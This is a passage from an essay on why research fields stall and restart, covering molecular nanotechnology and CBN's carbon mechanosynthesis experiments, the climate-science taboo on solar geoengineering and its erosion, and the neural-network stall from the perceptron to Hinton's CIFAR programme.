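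The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, took up the question anyway, and its committee heard from both sides at a workshop on molecular manufacturing in February 2005. Its 2006 review of the initiative had a chapter on the technical feasibility of "site-specific chemistry for large-scale manufacturing". Drexler, in *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, calls the committee's recommendations favourable and says they ran against federal science politics at the time. "Favourable" may be a little strong, because by his own earlier summary, the committee thought that calculations were not enough and that only experiments could answer the critical questions, which is a reason to fund experiments but not a prediction that they will succeed.

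Few experiments followed. IEEE Spectrum's *Is a Lack of Government Funding Holding Back Molecular Nanotechnology?* observed that two of the field's leading figures, Ralph Merkle and Robert Freitas, had continued to publish theoretical calculations, while laboratory work such as Philip Moriarty's in Britain remained rare. Drexler and his supporters blamed a lack of money. The article disputed this because Google and NASA were then funding Singularity University, which taught people about the future that nanotechnology would supposedly bring. It argued that if donors would fund such teaching, someone would surely fund an experiment.

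Drexler's admirers included rich technology entrepreneurs, so the field had possible funders outside government all along. That is a good reason not to blame everything on the federal government. The entrepreneurs may have deferred to the chemists, or been more interested in visions of the technology than in surface chemistry. Or hardly anyone may have brought them a convincing experimental plan.

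### How the field made enemies

Sociologists use the term *boundary work* for scientists' efforts to mark some people or ideas as outside real science. *Bounding an emerging technology* (Kaplan and Radin, 2011) argues that Drexler and Smalley were both doing this in their 2003 exchange. Smalley told Drexler that he was living in "a pretend world" and had walked away from real chemistry. Drexler told Smalley that the questions reached beyond chemistry into systems engineering, a field in which Smalley's Nobel Prize in chemistry would presumably carry less weight.

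Kaplan and Radin think the magazine did boundary work too. *Chemical & Engineering News* is close to scientific publishing but is also meant for a wider audience. They argue that such publications drew Drexler and Smalley into a controversy that reduced a complicated set of uncertainties to two opposing positions, attracted readers and influenced policy and research agendas. Nobody wrote a letter arguing that a few of these reactions might work and should be tried.

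Drexler's side had also given chemists reasons to dislike it. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser, 2017), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy Project, describes how advocates of molecular nanotechnology went to the general public before they had done much technical work. Their media coverage irritated scientists who thought their own work was more real, and some of these scientists wrongly suspected that the coverage had brought in a lot of money. Advocates were also dismissive of mainstream chemistry, the most natural field for them to recruit and raise funds from.

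Muehlhauser found the same pattern in cryonics, the practice of preserving people at low temperature after death in the hope that future medicine will revive them. Researchers in the neighbouring field of cryobiology responded much more harshly than anyone had in the Drexler dispute. They called cryonicists frauds until the cryonicists threatened to sue. They changed a professional society's bylaws to keep cryonicists out, and denied promotion to cryobiologists associated with cryonics. They threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels, so cryonicists had to build their own. They also urged California's board of funeral directors to investigate cryonicists and shut them down. Most of this comes from a history by Mike Darwin, who was a cryonicist and not a neutral source.

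Both fields survived, largely on philanthropists' money, but grew slowly. Only about 250 people had entered cryonic storage in roughly half a century. Muehlhauser says that doubts about whether either technology could work might entirely explain the slow growth, and he is very uncertain whether the hostility made much difference. These two cases cannot settle whether provoking neighbouring fields slows a field's growth, because we would also need to look at fields that provoked their neighbours and grew anyway.

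### Was the science the obstacle?

Jones rejects the popular story that unimaginative scientists stole Drexler's word and his money. One reason is that nanotechnology was never a single field that anyone could steal. Another is that *Engines of Creation* arguably had too little detail to support a laboratory research programme, so a sympathetic chemist with a grant might not have known which experiment to do first.

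The history of microscopy gives this view some support. In 1989 Don Eigler of IBM spelled out the company's name by moving individual atoms with a scanning tunnelling microscope. This seemed to vindicate Drexler, and many laboratories bought similar instruments, which were fairly cheap. But Jones reports that Eigler's work proved difficult to build on. Jones took an active part in these debates and does not claim to be neutral, but he is not hostile to Drexler and thinks it a serious mistake to leave him out of the history.

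Drexler's sympathisers also drifted away from the idea of rigid little machines. The statistician Cosma Shalizi read *Engines of Creation* around 1990 and was convinced, but had stopped believing in it by 2004. In a July 2026 update to the web page *Nanotechnology* (1995), Shalizi writes that people inspired by Drexler ended up on projects that were much wetter and more random, closer to chemistry than to clockwork, and that this was not because they were too "hide-bound". Even Drexler came to think that the most promising route began with biological molecules and self-assembly. Open Philanthropy lists Drexler and Jones among those who preferred this "soft" pathway, while Moriarty was keener on the "hard" one, which uses scanning microscopes.

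Military funding might have overridden the chemists' doubts, and *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast* asks why the American military never provided any. Its author once thought that nanotechnology would probably exist by now if there had been credible fears in 2001 that al-Qaeda was researching it, but no longer believes this.

Technical difficulty is a good explanation for why nobody has built an assembler, but a weaker one for why so few people tried to place a single carbon atom where they wanted it. That experiment was modest by comparison, and a National Research Council committee had asked for experiments. The chemists' hostility and the lack of federal money probably did matter here.

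### A banknote company pays for the experiments

Serious experimental work eventually began in Ottawa at CBN Nano Technologies, incorporated in 2017. Its sister company, the Canadian Bank Note Company, has been in business since 1897 and makes passports, currency and lottery systems. In July 2019 Canada's industry minister announced C$40 million from the Strategic Innovation Fund, a government fund for business investment, towards a C$220 million project. The Government of Canada's *Minister Bains announces investment that will position Canada as global leader* (2019) explains that the banknote company was interested because atomically precise features could make documents much harder to forge. The company's president called it the largest research investment in its history.

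Neither funder needed the approval of American nanotechnologists, so both match the outside funder in the restart model. The announcement also promised better health care, less pollution and efficient solar energy, much as Peterson had promised Congress benefits in 2003, and it did not mention grey goo.

The project also relied on people who had kept working on the idea. Freitas and Merkle had been designing tools for placing carbon since the early 2000s. Both co-wrote the company's main 2026 paper, which has 47 authors and credits the two of them and one colleague with securing the funding. They were champions in the sense used here, though they took a long time to find a patron.

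This case mostly meets the fourth test of a stall with social causes, that work resumes when money or status changes without a technical breakthrough. The scanning tunnelling microscope dates from 1981, and physicists were using it to remove hydrogen atoms from silicon in the 1990s. The important new inventions came out of the project after the money had arrived. But the company needed about eight years and a large staff to publish its first main result, so the chemists who thought the work was hard were right. A small grant in 2004 would probably have produced very little.

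### Placing carbon on silicon

A scanning tunnelling microscope normally moves a sharp metal tip over a surface and measures a tiny current across the gap, which reveals individual atoms. The tip makes a poor chemical tool because nobody knows exactly how its last few atoms are arranged, and that arrangement can change during an experiment. CBN's scientists reversed the design, so the moving part is a chip with a flat silicon end, and tall molecules standing on the surface opposite it act as the tips. Each molecule has a known structure, so the scientists can use it for both imaging and chemistry.

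Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used molecules with three legs, a rigid cage containing a germanium atom, and two carbon atoms on top under a protective cap of iodine. They worked at 4 kelvin, about −269°C, and went through these steps:

1. They covered the silicon chip with hydrogen so that it would not react, then used voltage pulses to remove two hydrogen atoms. This left two silicon atoms ready to form bonds.
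2. They moved the molecule away from that spot and raised the voltage to knock off its iodine cap, exposing the reactive carbon.
3. They lined up the molecule with the gap between the two silicon atoms and set the voltage to zero, so that only mechanical movement could drive the reaction.
4. They brought the surfaces together and pulled them apart, going 50 picometres closer each time, which is less than half the length of the carbon pair. After each increase in depth they took an image to see whether anything had changed.
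5. At the right distance, according to their simulations, the outer carbon atom bonds to one silicon atom. As the surfaces separate, the bond between carbon and germanium breaks, and the carbon pair tips over and bonds to the second silicon atom.
6. They moved to a fresh molecule and used it to photograph the result.

To make a longer chain, they repeated the process with a new molecule positioned under a carbon pair already in place. The two pairs formed a chain of four carbon atoms, in an arrangement on silicon that nobody had reported before. The table gives the results for building two such chains side by side.

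| Step | Successes | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place the first carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% | 89–96% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% | 91–99% |
| Extend one pair to four carbons | 45 of 49 | 92% | 81–97% |
| Extend the other pair to four carbons | 27 of 32 | 84% | 68–93% |

In nine of the 351 attempts, the tool picked up a nearby hydrogen atom instead of delivering its carbon. The group also arranged nine carbon pairs in an X. The finished structures stayed intact for days or weeks at the same low temperature.

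### What the result settles

Smalley had asked whether Drexler really thought that complex chemistry was possible "with only dry surfaces and a vacuum". Cowie and colleagues did simple chemistry under those conditions, without enzymes, water or the "fingers" in Smalley's argument. The tool also let go, which was not certain beforehand, because they had calculated that the carbon–germanium bond that had to break had almost the same strength as the carbon–silicon bond that had to hold. Smalley's "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" objections were wrong, at least for these reactions.

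He was right that pushing molecules together is not enough. On bare silicon, without the hydrogen coating and the two prepared atoms, this kind of carbon transfer gives a wide range of products. Cowie and colleagues conclude that preparing the surface matters as much as choosing the tool. But the experimenters changed the conditions until they got the product they wanted, which is the remedy Drexler had suggested.

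Smalley's claim that the list of workable reactions would be very short still stands, although the list has grown. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, used the same method to remove a chosen hydrogen atom. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, a commentary on the company's work, reports that this succeeded in 27 of 28 trials. In June 2026 the company reported removing single silicon atoms, in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026). The first tool sometimes left its carbon behind instead. After the chemists changed its central atom and shortened its legs, the new tool removed silicon in all 163 tests, 100 of them at 77 kelvin, a much easier temperature to reach.

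Biostasis is a cryonics publication whose readers hope that molecular machines will one day repair frozen patients, so any bias in its coverage is likely to favour the technology. Even so, it says that these experiments do not amount to an assembler. The company can now add carbon pairs and remove two kinds of atom, but it would need many more reactions and several more elements to build a useful machine.

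Errors would also accumulate. Multiplying the four success rates in the table gives about a 70% chance of completing even the eight-carbon pattern without a mistake. At a 93% success rate per step, a 100-step structure would come out perfect about once in 1,400 tries. The operators can see each mistake, and in one case they removed an unwanted silicon atom, but they would need to correct errors routinely and automatically.

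An assembler would have to make its own tools and the machinery that moves them. CBN's chemists make the tools by ordinary synthesis, and a laboratory microscope positions them. Each tool molecule can deliver its carbon only once, and then the operators have to find another. Nothing in the experiment copies itself or comes close. According to Biostasis, CBN's next experiments involve carbon groups that include hydrogen. Some of these groups are lopsided, so the tool will have to control which way they point as well as where they land.

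## Solar geoengineering: a taboo among climate scientists

Chemists could reasonably doubt that Drexler's machines would work, but climate scientists have had much better evidence that reflecting sunlight would cool the Earth, because large volcanic eruptions already do this. An eruption can push sulphur into the stratosphere, above most of the weather, where it forms tiny droplets that reflect some sunlight back into space. *Solar geoengineering* would do something similar on purpose. For decades most climate scientists avoided studying it, although no law stopped them.

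### What it would cost and what could go wrong

The most studied method is stratospheric aerosol injection, in which aircraft would release sulphur or other reflective particles at high altitude. The Earth reflects about 31% of the sunlight that reaches it, and raising this to about 32% would offset the average warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Skeptical Science's *Revisiting the Geoengineering Question* explains that sulphur in the stratosphere cools about 50 times as effectively as sulphur lower down, so aircraft would need to carry much less of it.

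In a March 2023 case study published by AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger estimates that solar geoengineering would directly cost $1–10 billion a year. He puts the benefit to the world at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century, less perhaps $100 billion in side effects such as lower output from solar panels. The United Nations Environment Programme has reported a higher direct cost of about $18 billion a year for each degree of cooling, which is still tiny compared with the damage that warming could do.

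It is less clear that any one country or city had a strong reason to pay for deployment. Heninger estimates that a large country would gain around $10 billion a year, and that a coastal city could protect itself as cheaply with levees. Most of the damage from warming is also still to come, so AI Impacts is not surprised that no country has deployed the technology. The lack of research is harder to explain, because research costs much less than deployment.

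Stratospheric particles pose serious hazards: they would change rainfall patterns and might damage the ozone layer, and they would not stop carbon dioxide from making the oceans more acidic. Skeptical Science adds that spraying would be politically risky, because a country that started it could be blamed whenever a monsoon came late.

The particles also fall out of the stratosphere within a few years, so someone would have to keep replacing them. If the replacement stopped while carbon dioxide was still high, the warming that the particles had prevented would arrive quickly, an effect climate scientists call "termination shock". The atmospheric chemist Frank Keutsch, quoted on the web page *SAI Stratospheric Aerosol Injection*, compares the method to painkillers. If emissions continue, the patient needs ever larger doses, and sudden withdrawal can be disastrous.

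Heninger considers these risks much smaller than those of letting climate change continue. That may be right, but this judgment relies heavily on computer models, which are least certain about regional effects such as rainfall.

### Why scientists stayed away

In 1965, President Lyndon Johnson's science advisers mentioned making the Earth more reflective, and in 1974 the Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko proposed burning sulphur in aircraft. In 1996 the journal *Climatic Change* published papers from a symposium on whether humanity could or should engineer the climate. Scientists could evidently raise the subject in print, but few did. *Was breaking the taboo on research on climate engineering via albedo modification* (Lawrence and Crutzen, 2017) describes the research before the early 2000s as very limited.

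Geoengineering was "pretty taboo for a long time" because people saw it as a way to deter emissions cuts, the climate scientist Jessica Wan said in *'It's extremely controversial'* (O'Callaghan, 2026). According to a critical essay in the EuTRACE Journal (2013), almost all climate scientists once frowned on the research, and even on discussing it in public. They feared that governments would use a possible technical fix as an excuse to keep burning fossil fuels. Economists call this a moral hazard, by analogy with people who take less care once insured.

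A scientist who stayed silent for this reason was practising deliberate restraint, because the aim was to prevent harm. That harm could occur even if nobody used the technology, since learning that it might work could weaken the case for cutting emissions. Another scientist might have thought the research harmless but avoided it because colleagues would disapprove. That is a social cause, though both motives leave the same gap in the published research.

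The two motives also reinforced each other. If most of a field believes that a topic endangers the planet, researchers who don't share that belief will look irresponsible and be penalized if they study it. This makes geoengineering a mixed case on the third question, whether fear of harm drove the decision. It is a clearer case on the fourth, whether work resumed when status changed without a technical breakthrough.

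### Crutzen's essay

In 2006 Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work on the ozone layer, called for serious research into putting sulphur in the stratosphere. His reason was that efforts to cut emissions had been "grossly unsuccessful". According to the EuTRACE Journal, fellow scientists criticised him heavily.

Crutzen broke the taboo with an essay that Lawrence and Crutzen describe as the lead paper in a special section of *Climatic Change*. AI Impacts instead credits "the editor of a major climate journal", and Heninger's case study likewise calls Crutzen an editor of the journal. The confusion may come from the type of article, since *The Future Is the Termination Shock* (Malm 2023), a hostile account of geoengineering, also dates the end of the taboo to Crutzen's "editorial".

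Crutzen helped end the taboo by putting his own reputation behind the topic, which made it less embarrassing for other scientists to work on it. In Kitcher's credit model, he raised the share of the usual credit that a scientist could expect for doing so. An editor who changes a journal's policy, by contrast, removes a barrier for everyone who submits to it. The journals were not completely closed to the subject, since *Climatic Change* had already published on it ten years earlier.

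Crutzen had some help from the journal, which built a special section around his essay, and from the climate scientist Tom Wigley, who published a widely cited proposal the same year to combine geoengineering with emission cuts. It is hard to say how much later work came from Crutzen's fame and how much from the growing alarm about emissions that had prompted both men to write.

### How fast the papers multiplied

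AI Impacts says that the number of papers rose more than twentyfold in two years. It cites *Mapping the landscape of climate engineering* (Oldham, Szerszynski and colleagues, 2014), which searched a large database for publications up to 2013. The search covered both solar geoengineering and methods of removing carbon dioxide from the air, and the number of publications on each grew at very different rates.

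| What is counted | Starting point | Later figure | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar geoengineering only, Oldham and colleagues | 16 papers in 1990–2007, or 0.9 a year | 15 in 2008 | About 17 times |
| All climate engineering, Oldham and colleagues | 21 in 2007 | 72 in 2008 | 3.4 times |
| Geoengineering, Heninger's case study | 1–2 a year before 2006 | Over 50 in 2009 | At least 25 times |

The solar figures come close to AI Impacts' claim, but Heninger's numbers probably mix solar geoengineering with carbon removal. The starting point of one or two papers a year fits solar geoengineering alone, but "over 50" does not fit it well. Oldham and colleagues found 193 solar publications in total, and subtracting the years they report separately leaves 113 for 2009 to 2012, or about 28 a year. Fifty is much more plausible as a count of all climate engineering publications, and most of the 2008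 jump in that total was in carbon removal.

The seventeenfold increase was also smaller than it sounds, since it meant 15 publications in a year. By 2013 the annual total was 49, partly because of another special issue of *Climatic Change*. Some of these were news items and letters, and the search may have missed early papers that avoided the word "geoengineering". Still, publications did increase after nearly two decades at about one paper a year.

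Crutzen's essay could have this effect partly because the work was easy to start. Much of it consisted of running existing climate models with more particles in the simulated stratosphere. Oldham and colleagues found that the researchers included senior scientists who had come from other subjects, along with junior colleagues. The US National Center for Atmospheric Research, a leading centre for climate modelling, published the most on the subject. Myers found that scientists rarely move far from their existing work, and climate modellers could take up solar geoengineering with very little change to theirs.

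They also didn't need much new money. The US National Science Foundation and other public funders appear most often in the papers' acknowledgements, although little of the research was part of a geoengineering programme. Bill Gates had also given the University of Calgary money for research on the subject. RIFS, a research institute in Potsdam, announced a special issue of an American Geophysical Union journal to celebrate the essay's tenth anniversary.

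### The opposition moves outdoors

Heninger describes opposition at three levels: papers, outdoor experiments and deployment. Stopping work at one level also stops the later ones, because governments are unlikely to deploy something that nobody has tested. After Crutzen, opposition to papers weakened, but opposition to experiments did not.

A British group cancelled a planned balloon launch in 2012. Harvard's SCoPEx project, which Keutsch led, lasted longer. He told Undark (2025) that he took it on after much internal debate, because he wanted to use his expertise to address the effects of climate change. The team planned to eventually release particles in the stratosphere and study them, but the first flight, in Sweden, would have released nothing. In 2021 the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in the region, objected that nobody had consulted it and raised wider concerns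 about the technology. Harvard paused the flight, then cancelled the project in 2024.

People seem to have objected to what the balloon flight might lead to, since a balloon that releases nothing poses little physical danger. Katharine Ricke, a geoengineering researcher quoted in Undark's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024), said people were anxious about "what they will lead to next and next and next", and thought the anxiety was well founded.

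Heninger also blames climate scientists for the lack of experiments. Most of them oppose geoengineering, and they write the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which do not recommend experiments. Government funders appear to follow those reports. Environmental groups then campaign against the few proposals that get funding.

The barrier to outdoor experiments lasted much longer than the barrier to modelling, probably in large part because experiments need more approvals. A modelling paper needs one willing scientist, a computer and a journal. An outdoor experiment needs a funder, a university, usually an advisory committee, and a place whose government and residents will tolerate it. This is the unilateralist's curse in reverse, where each extra body with a veto makes a good project less likely to go ahead. Crutzen had the prestige to persuade other climate scientists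 to write papers, but the Saami Council had no reason to accept a flight because of it.

Law played a smaller part. In 2010 the parties to the UN Convention on Biological Diversity adopted what Oldham and colleagues call a "de facto moratorium" on climate engineering. It was not binding and came too late to explain the silence before 2006, but it may have made funders more cautious about experiments.

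The taboo did not stop all outdoor experiments. Russian researchers released aerosols near the ground between 2008 and 2010, and Australian scientists have tested equipment for brightening clouds since 2020. A British project released a little sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere in 2022, which Heninger overlooked in writing that neither of the two attempts at stratospheric experiments since 2010 had gone ahead. All of these tests were far too small to have a measurable effect on the global climate.

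### New money and new bans

Through 2024 the world had spent roughly $200 million on solar geoengineering research. *Geoengineering the stratosphere*, by Geoengineering Monitor, a group that campaigns against the technology, lists about €127 million in awards for 2025 alone, 89% of it from two new funders. About €62 million came from ARIA, a British government research agency, and €50 million went to a private company, Stardust Solutions. The list leaves out most private donors, who had paid for about half of earlier research.

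According to ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026), its £56.8 million programme is meant to find out whether cooling the climate could ever be feasible, safe and governable. ARIA is funding five outdoor experiments. One would thicken Arctic sea ice, two would spray seawater to make clouds more reflective, and a fourth would use electric charge to do the same. The fifth would expose milligrams of mineral dust to the stratosphere and bring all of it back. ARIA requires any effects to disappear within 24 hours.

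The experiments still need local consent in practice. ARIA's *Community engagement* explains that an independent committee can recommend refusing the money if a team has not involved the local community properly, but ARIA's *Oversight and governance* leaves the final funding decision to the agency. ARIA therefore resembles the outside funder in the restart model, because it can go ahead while much of the field disapproves, though its money cannot remove the objections of people who live near a test site.

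Stardust needs even less approval from climate scientists. Three physicists founded the company in 2023, and two of them had worked at Israel's Negev nuclear research centre. *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* (Young, 2026) reports that the company wants governments as customers. Stardust says it will not deploy its particles on its own. Holly Buck, who studies geoengineering at the University at Buffalo, argues that a profit-making company increases public distrust, which could damage legitimate research.

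Stardust's managers have also joined the argument over policy. In *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement*, Kushnir (2026) and three co-authors, including Stardust's co-founder Amyad Spector, argue that the world will need better measurements whatever it decides, and that engineered particles can help provide them. The point is reasonable, but Stardust has a commercial interest in it because it makes engineered particles.

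Opponents have tried to replace the old taboo with formal rules. In 2022 academics launched a campaign for an international non-use agreement, which would end public funding and ban outdoor experiments, patents and deployment. Hundreds of researchers signed in support. Supporters of research responded in 2023 with two open letters, one from more than 110 scientists and the other from about 150 experts.

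In the United States, the pressure comes from state legislatures. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (2026) reports that many of them introduced bills between 2024 and 2026 to ban or strictly regulate solar geoengineering, including outdoor research. Several bans became law. Many of their backers were worried about "chemtrails", a conspiracy theory that aircraft are secretly spraying the public, rather than about emissions policy. An experiment in a state with a ban would now face a legal barrier even if climate scientists supported it.

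Solar geoengineering has become more respectable among scientists and environmentalists. In early 2026 the Natural Resources Defense Council, a large American environmental group, announced its support for research, according to *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (March'2026)* (2026). In October more than 250 people from six continents met in Reykjavik for a three-day summit on deliberate intervention in the climate. Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) reports that they were still deeply divided over money, governance and deployment.

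### Did the taboo protect anyone?

Some researchers think the old reluctance was wise. Utrecht University's *Researching a technofix for the climate is dangerous. Or maybe it's essential?* records an argument between the political scientist Jeroen Oomen and the climate physicist Claudia Wieners. Oomen dislikes comparing research to fire insurance, because he thinks research makes a catastrophe more likely, while an insurance policy doesn't make a house more likely to burn down. Lazard, Bissett and Dyke (2025) warn that geoengineering could create new ecological and security threats and undermine the changes societies urgently need to make.

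If they are right, the taboo gave climate policy more time, but evidence that it did is hard to find. Governments were cutting emissions too slowly while the taboo held, as Crutzen complained. They adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, after scientists had been publishing freely on geoengineering for years. Governments might have promised more if nobody had mentioned geoengineering, but surveys, behavioural experiments and game-theory models have so far produced inconclusive results on moral hazard.

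Critics of the taboo argue that it left the world ignorant about geoengineering. AI Impacts points out that opponents object to experiments because nobody has shown that the technology is safe, which nobody can show without experiments. Ignorance would be especially harmful if some country used geoengineering anyway. Trish Lavery, who led one of ARIA's governance studies, notes that even people who would never use it may need to know how it would affect them if someone else did.

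This argument is stronger for modelling than for outdoor tests. Before 2006, scientists could have used the models of the day to study effects on rainfall and ozone at little cost and with no physical risk. Small experiments can show how particles behave, but only something close to deployment could show how the whole climate responds, so caution about experiments has held back knowledge less than AI Impacts implies.

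Better knowledge may not lead to better decisions. In three crisis simulations for ARIA, 35 academics, policy experts and others played governments and other parties negotiating over stratospheric particles. They never agreed on rules. National rivalry drove the talks, and participants often overlooked the scientists present.

The taboo on publishing papers was easy to maintain while almost nobody worked on the subject, and it broke down within about two years after a famous scientist objected to it. AI Impacts doubts that a similar taboo would work on AI, because so many people have already built careers in the field. The opposition to outdoor experiments has lasted much longer, and ARIA and Stardust are now testing whether money can overcome it.

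## Neural networks: a stall inside AI itself

AI research has already been through a long stall. Most of the field gave up on neural networks in the late 1960s and lost interest again around 2000, although today's most capable AI systems descend from them. Almost nobody thought neural networks were dangerous at the time. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) quotes an Oklahoma newspaper headline about a "Frankenstein Monster" designed by the Navy, but the machine's inventor complained only that such coverage made the work look unscientific. The case is therefore useful for showing how many people it took to keep research going on an unfashionable kind of AI, not as an example of dangerous research that stalled.

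### The perceptron

In July 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt and the US Office of Naval Research (ONR) presented the perceptron to the press in Washington. The perceptron, a simplified model of brain cells, could learn from examples. After training on 30 or 40 squares, a version simulated on an IBM computer correctly identified whether a square was on the left or the right of its field of view 97 times out of 100. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected later versions to walk, talk, reproduce and be conscious.

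Rosenblatt's team then built one, the Mark I Perceptron. *The machine that learned too early* (2026) describes it as a grid of 400 photocells wired at random to 512 "association units", which connected to eight output units. A dial set the strength, or weight, of each adjustable connection, and electric motors turned the dials as the machine learned.

An output unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and switches on if the total is above a threshold. During training, the machine changes the weights only when it gives a wrong answer, in the direction that would have made the answer less wrong. Rosenblatt claimed that if some set of weights gives the right answer every time, this procedure will find such a set after a finite number of changes. Marvin Minsky didn't believe this at first but later accepted that it was mathematically correct.

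But sometimes no such weights exist. The perceptron treated images as similar if they covered the same photocells, so it could distinguish images on the left from images on the right, but not squares from triangles of the same size in random positions.

### Why one layer cannot compute "exclusive or"

The best-known example of the problem is "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose a single unit has two inputs, each either 0 or 1, with weights *a* and *b*, and switches on when the weighted total is above a threshold *t*. To compute exclusive or, it has to meet four conditions:

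- With both inputs off, the total is 0 and the unit must stay off, so *t* ≥ 0.
- With only the first input on, it must switch on, so *a* > *t*.
- With only the second input on, it must switch on, so *b* > *t*.
- With both on, it must stay off, so *a* + *b* ≤ *t*.

Adding the two middle conditions gives *a* + *b* > 2*t*. Since *t* is not negative, 2*t* is at least *t*, so *a* + *b* is greater than *t*. That contradicts the last condition, so no weights will work.

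A second layer solves the problem. One unit switches on when at least one input is on, and another when both are. A third unit subtracts the second unit's output from the first's and switches on if the result is above 0.5, which happens only when exactly one input is on. Readers discussing Yuxi Liu's essay *The Perceptron Controversy* point out that a single unit can compute "not both" (NAND). Engineers can build any logic circuit from NAND gates, so networks with enough layers can compute anything a logic circuit can.

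Minsky and the mathematician Seymour Papert, both at MIT, proved much more than this in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. They allowed a fixed layer of detectors between the image and the output unit, and asked how much of the image any one detector would need to cover. A perceptron can determine whether the number of lit points is odd or even only if at least one detector covers the whole image. They also showed that perceptrons have trouble determining whether a figure is in one piece. An ordinary computer can do both tasks easily by going through the points in order.

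None of this ruled out networks with several layers of adjustable weights. Researchers in the 1960s knew that such networks would be more powerful, but they had no good way to train them. When such a network gives a wrong answer, Rosenblatt's rule does not show which earlier units to change.

### How the book came to close the subject

Olazaran's *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996) argues that the book's mathematics did not justify giving up on neural networks as a whole. People read the book as if it did because a rival school of AI was taking over the field's money and authority. The popular story is still that the book ended neural network research, and IISc's *The Perceptron* (2026) says that it "triggered the first AI winter".

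The rival to neural networks was symbolic AI. *Deep Learning for AI*, by Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, calls symbolic AI "logic-inspired" and neural networks "brain-inspired". In symbolic AI, programmers write rules for reasoning and apply them to symbols that represent knowledge. A neural network learns from data by changing the connections between its units.

The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) provided about 75% of American AI funding for ten years from 1964, and it favoured a few centres that worked on symbolic AI. Marvin Denicoff, who worked at ONR, told Olazaran that his agency could give about $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA could give hundreds of thousands or millions. The symbolic centres also had the best access to computers. A neural network group at the Stanford Research Institute did not get a computer for its simulations until 1964, late in its project.

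Minsky and Papert wrote *Perceptrons* partly because of how research money was being spent. Papert later recalled "some hostility" behind the research and said that misleading uses of neural networks were wasting funds and effort. For networks with more layers, he and Minsky offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and they called testing this judgement an important research problem. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied in a 1970 review that the potential of perceptrons was "still mostly unexplored", but few people took up the problem. Minsky said in 1981 that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared before the book and that it "put a stop to those".

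This probably overstates the book's effect, because most of the field had left before it came out. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had moved on to antennas and telephone systems. The Stanford Research Institute group ran out of money for neural networks in 1966 and switched to robotics. Rosenblatt kept working, but Denicoff was certain that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before 1969. Congress then required military agencies to show that the research they funded had a direct military use. A Cornell colleague said that Rosenblatt's grants, once worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, "melted like summer snow". Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

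Olazaran's interviews also contain evidence for the technical explanation. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at ONR and remained sympathetic, thought a larger machine would have been pointless with the components of the time. Denicoff doubted that more money would have made the difference. Discover's *We Almost Gave Up On Building Artificial Brains* quotes the view that the field fell out of favour mainly because nobody could work out how to train several layers.

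Olazaran gives this explanation little weight, partly because of his method. His thesis supervisor was Donald MacKenzie, who later argued that nuclear weapons could be uninvented. Olazaran worked in a tradition that treats technical superiority as a result of winning a scientific controversy, so it never uses superiority to explain who won. A historian following that rule cannot conclude that perceptrons lost because they didn't work very well. Still, his evidence shows that rivalry over money made a real technical problem look like proof of failure. Doubts about single-layer machines were a good reason to fund research on training several layers, but ARPA funded symbolic AI instead.

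### The people who carried on

In the 1970s a small number of researchers continued to work on neural networks. Olazaran names five in Europe, five in the United States and two in Japan, though he says the list is incomplete. Many now presented their work as neuroscience or psychology. Soviet geneticists had survived in a similar way, by taking jobs in physics and chemistry institutes. The neural network researchers' change of label was partly sincere, since many of them did want to understand the brain.

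One of the twelve was Geoffrey Hinton, who in 1986 worked with David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams to publish an influential account of *backpropagation*, a way to train several layers at once. The network calculates an answer layer by layer, and the algorithm compares it with the correct one. The algorithm then works backwards from the output, using calculus to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The units must respond gradually instead of switching abruptly on or off, so that a small change in a weight has a small, measurable effect.

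Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, dates the method's invention to 1963 and an independent reinvention to 1976. So people outside the field already had the missing method when Minsky and Papert published their book, but hardly anyone was looking for a way to use it on neural networks. This is probably the best evidence that the field's small size delayed progress.

Backpropagation drew many people back to neural networks, and by the early 1990s the networks could read handwritten digits, pronounce English text and play strong backgammon. But they took a long time to train, and other methods often did as well on the small datasets of the time. Support vector machines, a popular alternative, had tidier mathematics and were easier to train. By the early 2000s neural networks were out of fashion again. According to Toronto Life, Hinton's laboratory had about ten students, and they had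 few job prospects.

### Half a million dollars a year

Hinton had moved to the University of Toronto in 1987 with support from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which pays for groups of researchers to work together across universities. Sandusky (2024), in *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*, reports that in 2004 Hinton and colleagues including Yoshua Bengio successfully proposed a new programme, Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception. Hinton led it for ten years.

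*'Future leaders'* (Hemmadi, 2024) reports that CIFAR put up $2.5 million over five years. The first summer school, in July 2005, had 28 people in a windowless room. Most came from Hinton's laboratory or small groups around Bengio in Montreal and Yann LeCun in New York. Students worked on the same problems and sometimes beat each other to the answer. In early 2014 the summer school still had only about 40 people.

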